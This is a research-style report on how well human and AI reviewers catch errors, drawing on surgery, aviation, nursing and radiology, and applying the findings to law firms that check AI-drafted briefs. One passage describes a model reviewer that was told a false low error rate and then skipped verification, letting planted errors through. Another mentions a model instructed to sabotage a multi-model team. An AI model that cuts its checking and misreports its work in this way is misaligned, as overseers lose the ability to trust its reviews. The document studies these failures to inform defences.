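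Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They cite the Dutch hospital, where the odds of death were 77% lower after the hospital introduced the checklist, but only for patients whose teams completed it. Patients whose teams completed part of it did no better than before. Urbach and colleagues think much of this difference comes from which patients got the full checklist. For example, staff may skip items in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway. A law firm could make a similar mistake by crediting a verification form because briefs with a complete form contain fewer errors. Those briefs may be better because lawyers fill in the form when they have plenty of time.

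Observers found incomplete use in American hospitals too. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that compliance varied between surgical specialties. Seniority also matters, as it did in airline cockpits. According to *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*, an audit of one hospital, the most common barrier in earlier research was resistance from individual team members, especially senior doctors. A nurse who has to record whether the team used the list may find it easier to tick the box than to stop a surgeon who has already picked up the scalpel.

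### Correct counts and sponges left behind

Sponge counts give the clearest evidence of staff recording a check as passed when something was wrong. Surgeons pack gauze sponges into a wound to soak up blood, and staff count them to make sure they all come out. Steelman, Shaw and colleagues (2018), in *Retained surgical sponges*, reviewed 319 cases in which a sponge was left in the patient. American hospitals had reported most of them voluntarily to the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. Staff had counted the sponges in 247 of these cases and recorded the count as correct in 199 of those (81%).

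Other researchers got similar results. The trade magazine PSQH gives a figure of 88% from the malpractice claims that Gawande, Studdert and colleagues examined in *Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery* (2003). That figure also covers only cases in which staff did a count.

The database leaves out cases where a count reveals a missing sponge and the surgeon finds it before closing the wound, so these figures don't mean that 81% or 88% of counts are wrong. Steelman and colleagues cite earlier research that put the catch rate of counting at about 77%, and an estimate that surgeons leave an object behind in one of every 5,500 operations. So a count recorded as correct is almost always right, and staff have good reason to trust it. But when the count is wrong, that trust delays the discovery of the sponge. Where the timing was known, about half of the patients had gone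 home before anyone found it.

Most alarms from counting are false. Relias Media's *Counts are good, but not enough, study finds* reports that when the numbers didn't match, an item was really in the patient only 1.6% of the time. That is about 60 false alarms for each real one, far worse than the citation checker that Liu and colleagues tested, which raised three false alarms for every two real ones. After searching for dozens of sponges that turned out to be in the bin, staff could easily start to assume that the next mismatch is a counting mistake too.

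A wrong count can also prevent the next check, an X-ray. Hospitals have usually X-rayed patients when the count didn't match or nobody did one, so a patient whose count is wrongly recorded as correct may never get an X-ray. Steelman and colleagues put the catch rate of these X-rays at 67%. If counting catches 77% of items and only those patients get an X-ray, the two checks together find about 52%. If every patient got an X-ray regardless of the count, and the two checks missed items independently, they would find about 92%. However, the extra X-rays would take time and expose many patients to radiation without benefiting them.

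Some hospitals now use sponges with a chip that a handheld wand can detect. Steelman and colleagues recommend considering these sponges, and cite a trial in which the technology resolved 35 miscounts and no sponge was left inside a patient over 18 months. The technology found the sponge in eight of the 319 cases they reviewed, including six in which the count was recorded as correct. But in one of those cases staff ignored the alarm, and in five other cases the hospital had the equipment but nobody used it.

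A firm can apply this to AI drafts fairly cheaply. It should run a citation lookup on every brief, including those a lawyer has already marked as verified. If the firm runs the lookup only when a reviewer has doubts, it will miss the fake cases that convinced the reviewer.

### Ordering people to verify AI output

A rule to verify all AI output is closer to Ontario's order than to the veterans' programme. People can satisfy it by signing a form, so managers will soon see reported compliance near 100%, even if much of the output goes unchecked.

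The rule is also much vaguer than the surgical list, which requires specific people to confirm specific facts at a set moment. Like the note "citations verified", a signed form can mean anything from a full reading to a quick lookup. A partner who sees the same signature on two drafts can't tell which one still needs reading, and may skip a check she would have done without the form.

Courts and firms can still use mandates. The one at the veterans' hospitals required time for training and coaching as well as for briefings, and a firm could similarly require its lawyers to set aside enough hours for review. At fifteen minutes per citation, the firm in the earlier example would need 5,000 hours a year to check its 500 briefs, or nearly three full-time lawyers. If all 500 forms are marked "verified" but the lawyers recorded 1,000 hours on their time sheets, most of the checks probably didn't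 happen as described.

Reviewers can pad time sheets too, so a firm would also want evidence they don't write themselves. Legal databases could provide logs of which opinions each reviewer opened. The firm could then see if a reviewer never opened the eleventh case, though not whether she read the others carefully.

Finding out how many errors escape takes longer. If 2% of citations start out wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, an auditor would have to recheck about 500 citations, which takes 125 hours, to find one that escaped. The firm would learn more per hour by planting known errors in drafts, as long as someone removes them before filing. Fifty planted errors a year would be enough to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 90% one, no matter how many people wrote on their forms that everything was fine.

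## Do stakes, accountability and training make experts check harder?

People who rely on expert review usually assume that reviewers check more carefully when they could lose their jobs or licences over a mistake. Psychologists began testing this assumption in the 1990s, as airline cockpits became more automated.

### Accountability in the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed or gave wrong information. The pilots could catch these errors by looking at other instruments. Telling some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. In a comparison made afterwards, pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

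The second result is only a correlation, because the pilots' sense of accountability was not randomly assigned. A conscientious pilot may both feel responsible and check her instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Or pilots who had just checked carefully may have been more likely to call themselves accountable. Random assignment rules out such explanations, and the part of the experiment that used it found no clear effect. A firm might therefore gain more from hiring people who already feel responsible than from warning everyone else.

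But the lack of an effect is also weak evidence. Airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so the researchers' instructions may have added little, and mistakes in a simulator don't endanger anyone. The experiment added some pressure to people who already had a lot of it, so it can't show how pilots would behave with nothing at stake.

Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could look for. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there.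 A lawyer who certifies that she verified a brief may likewise believe she did and be mistaken.

Blind faith in the computer doesn't fully explain these errors. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared students who flew a simple simulator with and without a computer aid. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. At six points the aid failed to mention something the gauges showed, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. At six other points the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. They didn't look at the gauges even though they underestimated the aid, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

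The students had little at stake, so their error rates may not apply to professionals. They also responded correctly to more events overall with the aid (about 89 of 100) than without it (84). A firm can get better results with a tool even while its staff get worse at noticing the tool's mistakes.

### Training and experience

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. The other half got advice without errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted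 the model.

Doctors who got only good advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who got some bad advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20. The scores cover all six cases, but the second group got bad advice on only three. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three, the gap on the cases with bad advice was about 28 points.

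No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group. There was also no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it. The sample was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would suffer. GPT-4o is now an old model, though this matters less because the researchers chose the errors themselves. Still, current models probably wouldn't give bad advice on half of such cases.

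In the best-known study of experience, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale (described in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis). The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

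| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, it made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. So the study shows that experts can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

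A 2026 study in the same review tested omission errors. Researchers tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 scans with and without AI prompts. On scans where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This study was small too, and its scans contained an unusually high share of AI errors.

People may be too ready to take advice, whoever gives it. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice hurt doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A law partner may also be too ready to accept an associate's note that a citation is sound.

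Even so, radiologists can do better overall with AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read the scans without AI. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, and no more cancers than usual turned up between screenings. If the radiologists overlooked some cancers because the AI did, the additional cancers found with AI more than made up for them. This is much stronger evidence than the small reader studies, but the trial measured how many cancers were found, not how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, and a hospital can find more cancers with AI even if its doctors catch few of those mistakes.

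Experts may also lose some skill once they have AI. In the three months before four Polish clinics introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of their colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop.

### When errors become rare

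As AI tools improve, their reviewers have fewer errors to find. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in one artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from about 10% to between 30% and 40%.

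When targets are rare, people seem to give up the search sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. Earlier studies found that radiologists and airport security officers behave much like novices in this respect. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

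Feedback can make the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Lawyers rarely hear from anyone else whether they missed an error, which might protect them from the effect. But a lawyer who opens forty cases and finds them all correct gets much the same feedback from her own checking. Comparing a claim with a court opinion is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image, so the effect on document review could be smaller or larger.

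Suppose an AI tool's error rate falls from 10% of items to 1%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 90% to 40%. The errors that reviewers miss then fall from 1.0% of items (0.10 × 0.10) to 0.6% (0.01 × 0.60). Most of these experiments suggest a smaller drop in the catch rate, so the table also shows smaller drops.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 items | Items needed for 100 escaped errors |
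|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 65% | 35 | about 28,600 |
| 1% | 40% | 60 | about 16,700 |
| 1% | 0% | 100 | 10,000 |

Even if bored reviewers stop checking altogether, the better tool lets through no more errors per item than before, so a client with one brief is no worse off. But at a 40% catch rate, the total number of escaped errors rises once the volume of work grows by more than two-thirds. That could easily happen, because firms tend to use a tool more once it becomes cheaper and better. The total matters to a firm's insurer and to the courts that receive the filings.

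### Why a sensible reviewer checks less

A reviewer's catch rate can fall without boredom or carelessness. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time spent on checking and lost to errors. Each extra minute of checking finds less than the one before, so at some point another minute can be expected to save less than a minute.

The reviewer should stop when the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error falls to *k*/(*c* − *r*), where *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, *r* is the time to repair it, and *c* is the time to deal with one that escapes. In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, *r* is 10 and *c* is 600, which gives about 0.85%. The formula doesn't include the AI's error rate, so a better AI makes the work faster, but just as many errors escape until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking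 is no longer worthwhile.

On those numbers, if the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. If it gets 1% wrong, she should check for less than a minute and will catch only 15%. Higher stakes justify longer checks in this model. If the error rate is 1% but an escaped error costs ten times as much to deal with, she should again spend about 12 minutes on each draft and will catch about 92% of the errors.

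The model assumes the reviewer cares about all the losses from a missed error, but a client or an employer usually bears much of them. The employer then has to give her a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves, because reviewers have to be paid to look at output that is nearly always correct. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A firm may then reasonably accept occasional failures, delay adopting a better tool, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

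Suppose a lawyer values the fifteen minutes it takes to check a citation at $25. If 2% of citations are wrong and she would catch 90% of those, checking changes the result 1.8% of the time. A firm that pays her for each citation that turns out correct would have to pay about $1,390 per citation to make checking worth her time. Nearly all of that money would reward her for citations the AI had already gotten right. If only 0.2% of citations are wrong, the required payment rises to about $13,900.

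Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, it has to grow at least as fast as 1/*p* as the AI's error rate, *p*, falls, even if the firm checks only a random sample of the results. Pay might grow more slowly under other schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a certain overall accuracy, but the cost of any scheme that bases pay only on whether the final answers are correct grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

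The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so it doesn't cover fines or the loss of a licence. Penalties are cheaper for the firm because it doesn't have to reward every correct citation, but they only work if escaped errors are discovered. Suppose one in twenty is, and the lawyer then pays $5,000, as in *Mata*. Letting an error escape costs her $250 on average, so skipping a check saves her $25 at an expected cost of $4.50. A large penalty can therefore be a weak incentive if it is unlikely, although lawyers may still check because most would also worry about their reputation and their client.

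In some experiments, people made less effort when they had better AI. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a more accurate AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Recruiters with a worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that online fact-checkers made less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. But they also gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

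### Reviewers who misjudge the error rate

A reviewer can only decide how much to check if she has some idea how often the AI is wrong. Lijo tested what happens when that estimate is badly wrong, using AI models as the reviewers instead of people.

Lijo had the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs, each with nine financial figures for three companies. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The model could look up any figure in the companies' filings, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the model the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs.

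The reviewer could recognise the errors, since it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. A warning barely helped. In another version, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

This experiment is direct evidence about firms that use one AI to check another, but weaker evidence about human reviewers, who might notice errors piling up or grow suspicious of a tool's advertised accuracy. It also used a single model, with the costs written into its instructions. But people also need a source for their estimate of the error rate, and a new model can make that estimate out of date, as happened with ChatGPT and case citations.

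### Paying people to find errors

Experiments with bonuses have had modest results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked online workers to check whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. On the sentences where the AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence, workers without AI help scored 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, the bonus raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely statistically significant gain. But when workers saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, the bonus didn't stop them from accepting its mistakes.

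Other changes helped at least as much as bonuses. Workers who saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict, scored 73.3% without any bonus. In a later round, which used more practised workers, accuracy without AI help was 74.1%. Practice was not randomly assigned, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that experience with a specific checking task can improve accuracy.

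*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit from a more selective bonus. In the study, 180 people had five minutes to identify distorted images, with suggestions from an AI. One group earned a bonus for each image they solved correctly themselves. They accepted far fewer of the AI's suggestions outright, but their overall accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Some admitted choosing to "solve" images on which they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the money.

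Another group could earn the bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. Their overall accuracy rose to 65.3%, and on images that people tend to judge better than the AI, it rose by about 7.5 points. They also got through fewer images in the time available. The gain is real but small, and it depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. People would earn no bonus for catching an error the AI made with high confidence.

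These were online workers playing for small sums, so the results may understate what a professional would do for a large bonus or to keep a licence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets in visual search, but that how often a target appeared mattered more than the size of its reward. In another visual search experiment, filming people improved their overall detection but did not reduce the extra misses on rare targets.

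A firm could also pay reviewers for each real error they find, instead of for each correct result. In the earlier example, the bonus would still have to be about $1,390, but the firm would pay it on only 1.8% of citations, or about $25 per citation on average. This avoids the runaway cost, because the firm no longer pays for the AI's successes. But the rewards become very rare. If 0.2% of citations are wrong, a careful reviewer would spend about 140 hours checking for each $13,900 bonus, and many people would lose interest long before then.

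Yin and colleagues propose making rewards more frequent by planting known errors in a small share of the work and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In the same example, if a firm planted errors in 5% of citations, a bonus of about $560 would make checking worthwhile, however accurate the AI became. They support the scheme with proofs and simulations but haven't tried it on people. It works only if reviewers can't recognise planted errors without checking.

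Experiments on people do support planting targets, even without a bonus. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The students found more real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. False alarms did not rise significantly. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

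The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os, the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each letter. If a law firm plants only fake cases, its reviewers may get good at spotting those but no better at spotting misstated cases. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected. A firm could collect these from its own reviews, as long as its lawyers report the errors they find.

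Airports already add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. They tell screeners at once when they find one, and give more training to those who fall below a monthly standard. The main purpose has been to train and monitor staff, so its use doesn't prove that it helps screeners find more real weapons. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people read the scans.

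## Does a second checker add real protection?

A firm that doubts its reviewers can add another instead of trying to make each one more careful. Sagan's examples of safeguards that failed together are a reason to be cautious, but they don't show how much protection a firm loses when two checkers tend to miss the same things.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the errors in a draft. The share that gets past both is

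*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The table applies this to the firm in the earlier example, which starts each year with 400 wrong citations, and assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of them.

| *ρ* | Errors that both miss | Escaped errors in a year | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
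|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 29 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 48 | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 80 | 0% |

One reviewer alone would let 80 errors through. At *ρ* = 1, both reviewers miss the same 80, so the firm pays for a second reviewer without catching any more errors. Correlation increases the number of missed errors by a larger factor when the reviewers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors, independent reviewers let one error in 10,000 past both of them, but at *ρ* = 0.5 they let through about one in 200.

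Several things raise *ρ*. Reviewers with the same training tend to have the same blind spots, and a persuasive draft can mislead both in the same way. The second reviewer may trust the first. Each may also expect the other to look, which makes each of them miss more errors.

Even if two reviewers never speak to each other, their misses will be correlated if some errors are harder to find than others. In an earlier example, half of the wrong citations were fakes and half were misstatements. Reviewers caught 99% of the fakes and 50% of the misstatements, for an average of 74.5%. Two such reviewers working separately would together catch 87.5% of the errors, compared with 93.5% if their misses were independent. The difference corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.32.

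The firm can't easily see this in its own records. A common way to estimate the total number of errors is to multiply the numbers each reviewer found and divide by the number they both found. Subtracting the errors found from that total gives an estimate of how many both missed. At *ρ* = 0.5, each reviewer in the table finds 320 errors and they have 288 in common, so the estimated total is about 356. Together they found 352, so the firm would conclude that they missed only about four, when they actually missed 48. Planted errors avoid this problem because the firm knows how many there are.

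### Two-person crews

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. They compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the simple flight simulator described earlier, where the computer aid again failed to mention six events and gave six wrong instructions.

In Skitka's report on the experiment for NASA, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unmentioned events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If someone working alone misses about 31% of events, two people checking independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six.

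The pairs were handicapped because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot could press the buttons. With so few pairs, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. But real second checkers usually have other work too. A law partner who reviews an associate's brief between client calls is in much the same position as the co-pilot.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group had to verify and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who only had to verify and 3.84 for those who could. Requiring verification made no significant difference by itself, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each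 of the aid's messages. None of the training reduced omission errors, where the aid gives no alert and so people have no instruction to prompt a check.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found evidence that people put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. People who monitored an automated system in pairs, and expected only the pair's results to count, cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the pair's combined results were no better than one person's.

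Loafing can cancel most of the benefit of a second checker even when the two checkers' misses are uncorrelated. If a person working alone catches 80% of errors and loafing cuts that by a quarter, to 60%, two independent checkers together catch 84%. If their misses are correlated at *ρ* = 0.2, they catch 79%, slightly less than one person who expected no help.

In the same experiments, when people in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. A firm could therefore plant errors and measure each reviewer's catch rate instead of the team's. The feedback result is more encouraging than the experiment in which telling pilots they were accountable had no clear effect, perhaps because working in pairs gave people an excuse to monitor less and individual feedback removed it.

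People may also put in less effort when their partner is a machine. Gizmodo describes a German experiment in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards.

### Two nurses, one syringe

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. The second nurse is supposed to compare the drug and dose with the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse says "this is 5 milligrams of morphine" and the second agrees, researchers call that a *primed* check.

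At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of them. The nurses did one for 36 of those doses, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, so a manager who looked only at whether two nurses had checked would have seen high compliance.

The double-checks made no clear difference to the error rate. There were 72 errors per 100 doses when a double-check was required and 71 when it wasn't, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Because so few checks were independent, the study is good evidence against primed checks but can't show whether independent ones work.

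Where double-checks were optional, nurses made fewer errors when they chose to do one (29 per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they didn't). They may have known which doses needed a second look, or they may have chosen to check when they had more time and would have made fewer mistakes anyway.

A paediatric nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* explained why the full checking procedure seemed pointless for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague also hinder double-checking. They cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. A junior lawyer asked to check a partner's work may feel the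 same reluctance.

A randomised trial published in 2026 also tested independent checks by nurses in simulated wards. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, prepared medicines with errors planted among them. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, the pairs would have caught about 89%. The formula then gives a *ρ* of about 0.49, close to the middle of the range in the table, even though the procedure was designed to keep the nurses' checks separate.

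The average hides a big difference between more and less experienced nurses. Among those with at least five years' experience, a second checker raised the catch rate from 63% to 83%. Among the less experienced, the rate fell from 73% to 67%, though that drop could be chance. The formula predicts no drop if each nurse is as careful in a pair as she was alone, but the researchers found loafing, especially among the less experienced. So a firm that pairs two new associates may get less protection from the second than it expects.

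Evidence from real wards is still limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the studies reviewed reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, so one kind of check could be useful without the results showing it.

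### When a second reader helps

Breast screening offers much better evidence for second checkers. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton, 2018) analysed more than 800,000 mammograms and found that adding a second reader increased the number of cancers detected and reduced the number of women called back for further tests. If second readers had simply flagged more women, callbacks would have risen too.

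Radiologists have some advantages over the nurses. The second reader's whole task is to read the scan, whereas a nurse's check interrupts other work. Many screening centres also hide the first reader's verdict from the second. At centres that don't, second readers tend to agree when the first wants to call a woman back.

The Swedish screening trial described earlier, MASAI, tested whether AI could do part of the second reader's job. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

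The trial's final results came out in January 2026. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

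Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the trial's result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

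The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared more than two years later, or never. The trial hasn't shown whether finding them early saves lives.

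Even with that caution, the result is impressive. For most women, one radiologist with AI replaced two, and screening got no worse on any of these measures.

One likely reason is that software and people have different weaknesses. A radiologist may lose concentration late in the day, while software may misread an unusual scan that an experienced radiologist would understand. Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of cancers. Adding a second radiologist who also misses 20%, with a *ρ* of 0.5, would lower that to 12%. Adding an AI instead, with a *ρ* of only 0.1, would lower it to 7.8%, even though the AI misses 30% on its own. (When the miss rates differ, the formula becomes *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).) The MASAI trial can't show how much of its gain came from this difference in weaknesses, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks and so their readings weren't independent of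 it.

### Can another AI check the first?

In the MASAI trial, AI checked images alongside people. When a firm asks one language model to review another's draft, the two models may be much more alike than a person and an AI.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When models graded other models, they overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it too.

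Models also make the same mistakes as each other in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a lawyer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which one to believe.

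*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured *ρ* directly by having models pick the better of two answers and comparing their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be with independent errors. By the formula above, two models that each miss 8% would both miss about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

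These models come from three different companies, so buying the second checker from another vendor isn't enough to make it independent. Adding more models also helps less than it seems to. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and ten smaller open-weight judges (models that anyone can download, each asked in two ways) are equivalent to about 3.5. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a similar result, in which nine leading models were equivalent to about two.

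The errors of the leading models and the smaller ones had a correlation of only 0.07. A firm would want a second checker with such different weaknesses, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Pairing one with a leading model would reduce joint errors from 4.8% to about 3.6%. However, the two would disagree on about 35% of the questions, and the leading model would be wrong in only about one in eight of those disagreements. Someone would have to look into all of them, and would soon learn to side with the leading model.

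Using a different kind of AI as the second checker doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that their errors were still correlated. These studies all tested grading or answering questions, and models may differ more when they check a draft against a source. A program that looks up a citation in a database works almost nothing like the model that wrote it, so it is a more independent check for fake cases than a second language model working from memory.

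### Models that defer

Letting the models discuss their answers can make those answers worse. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models talked for four rounds before answering. In one task, they ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a shipwreck, and one model had the official expert reasoning. The teams did worse than that model would have done alone, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert.

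On difficult academic and mathematical questions, teams of AI models did 8 to 38% worse than their best member. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and bigger teams did worse. Pappu and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was. Compromising did limit the damage from a model instructed to sabotage the team. A firm that fears a single faulty checker might accept worse performance for that protection, but one that wants to catch subtle errors should collect each model's objections before the others see them.

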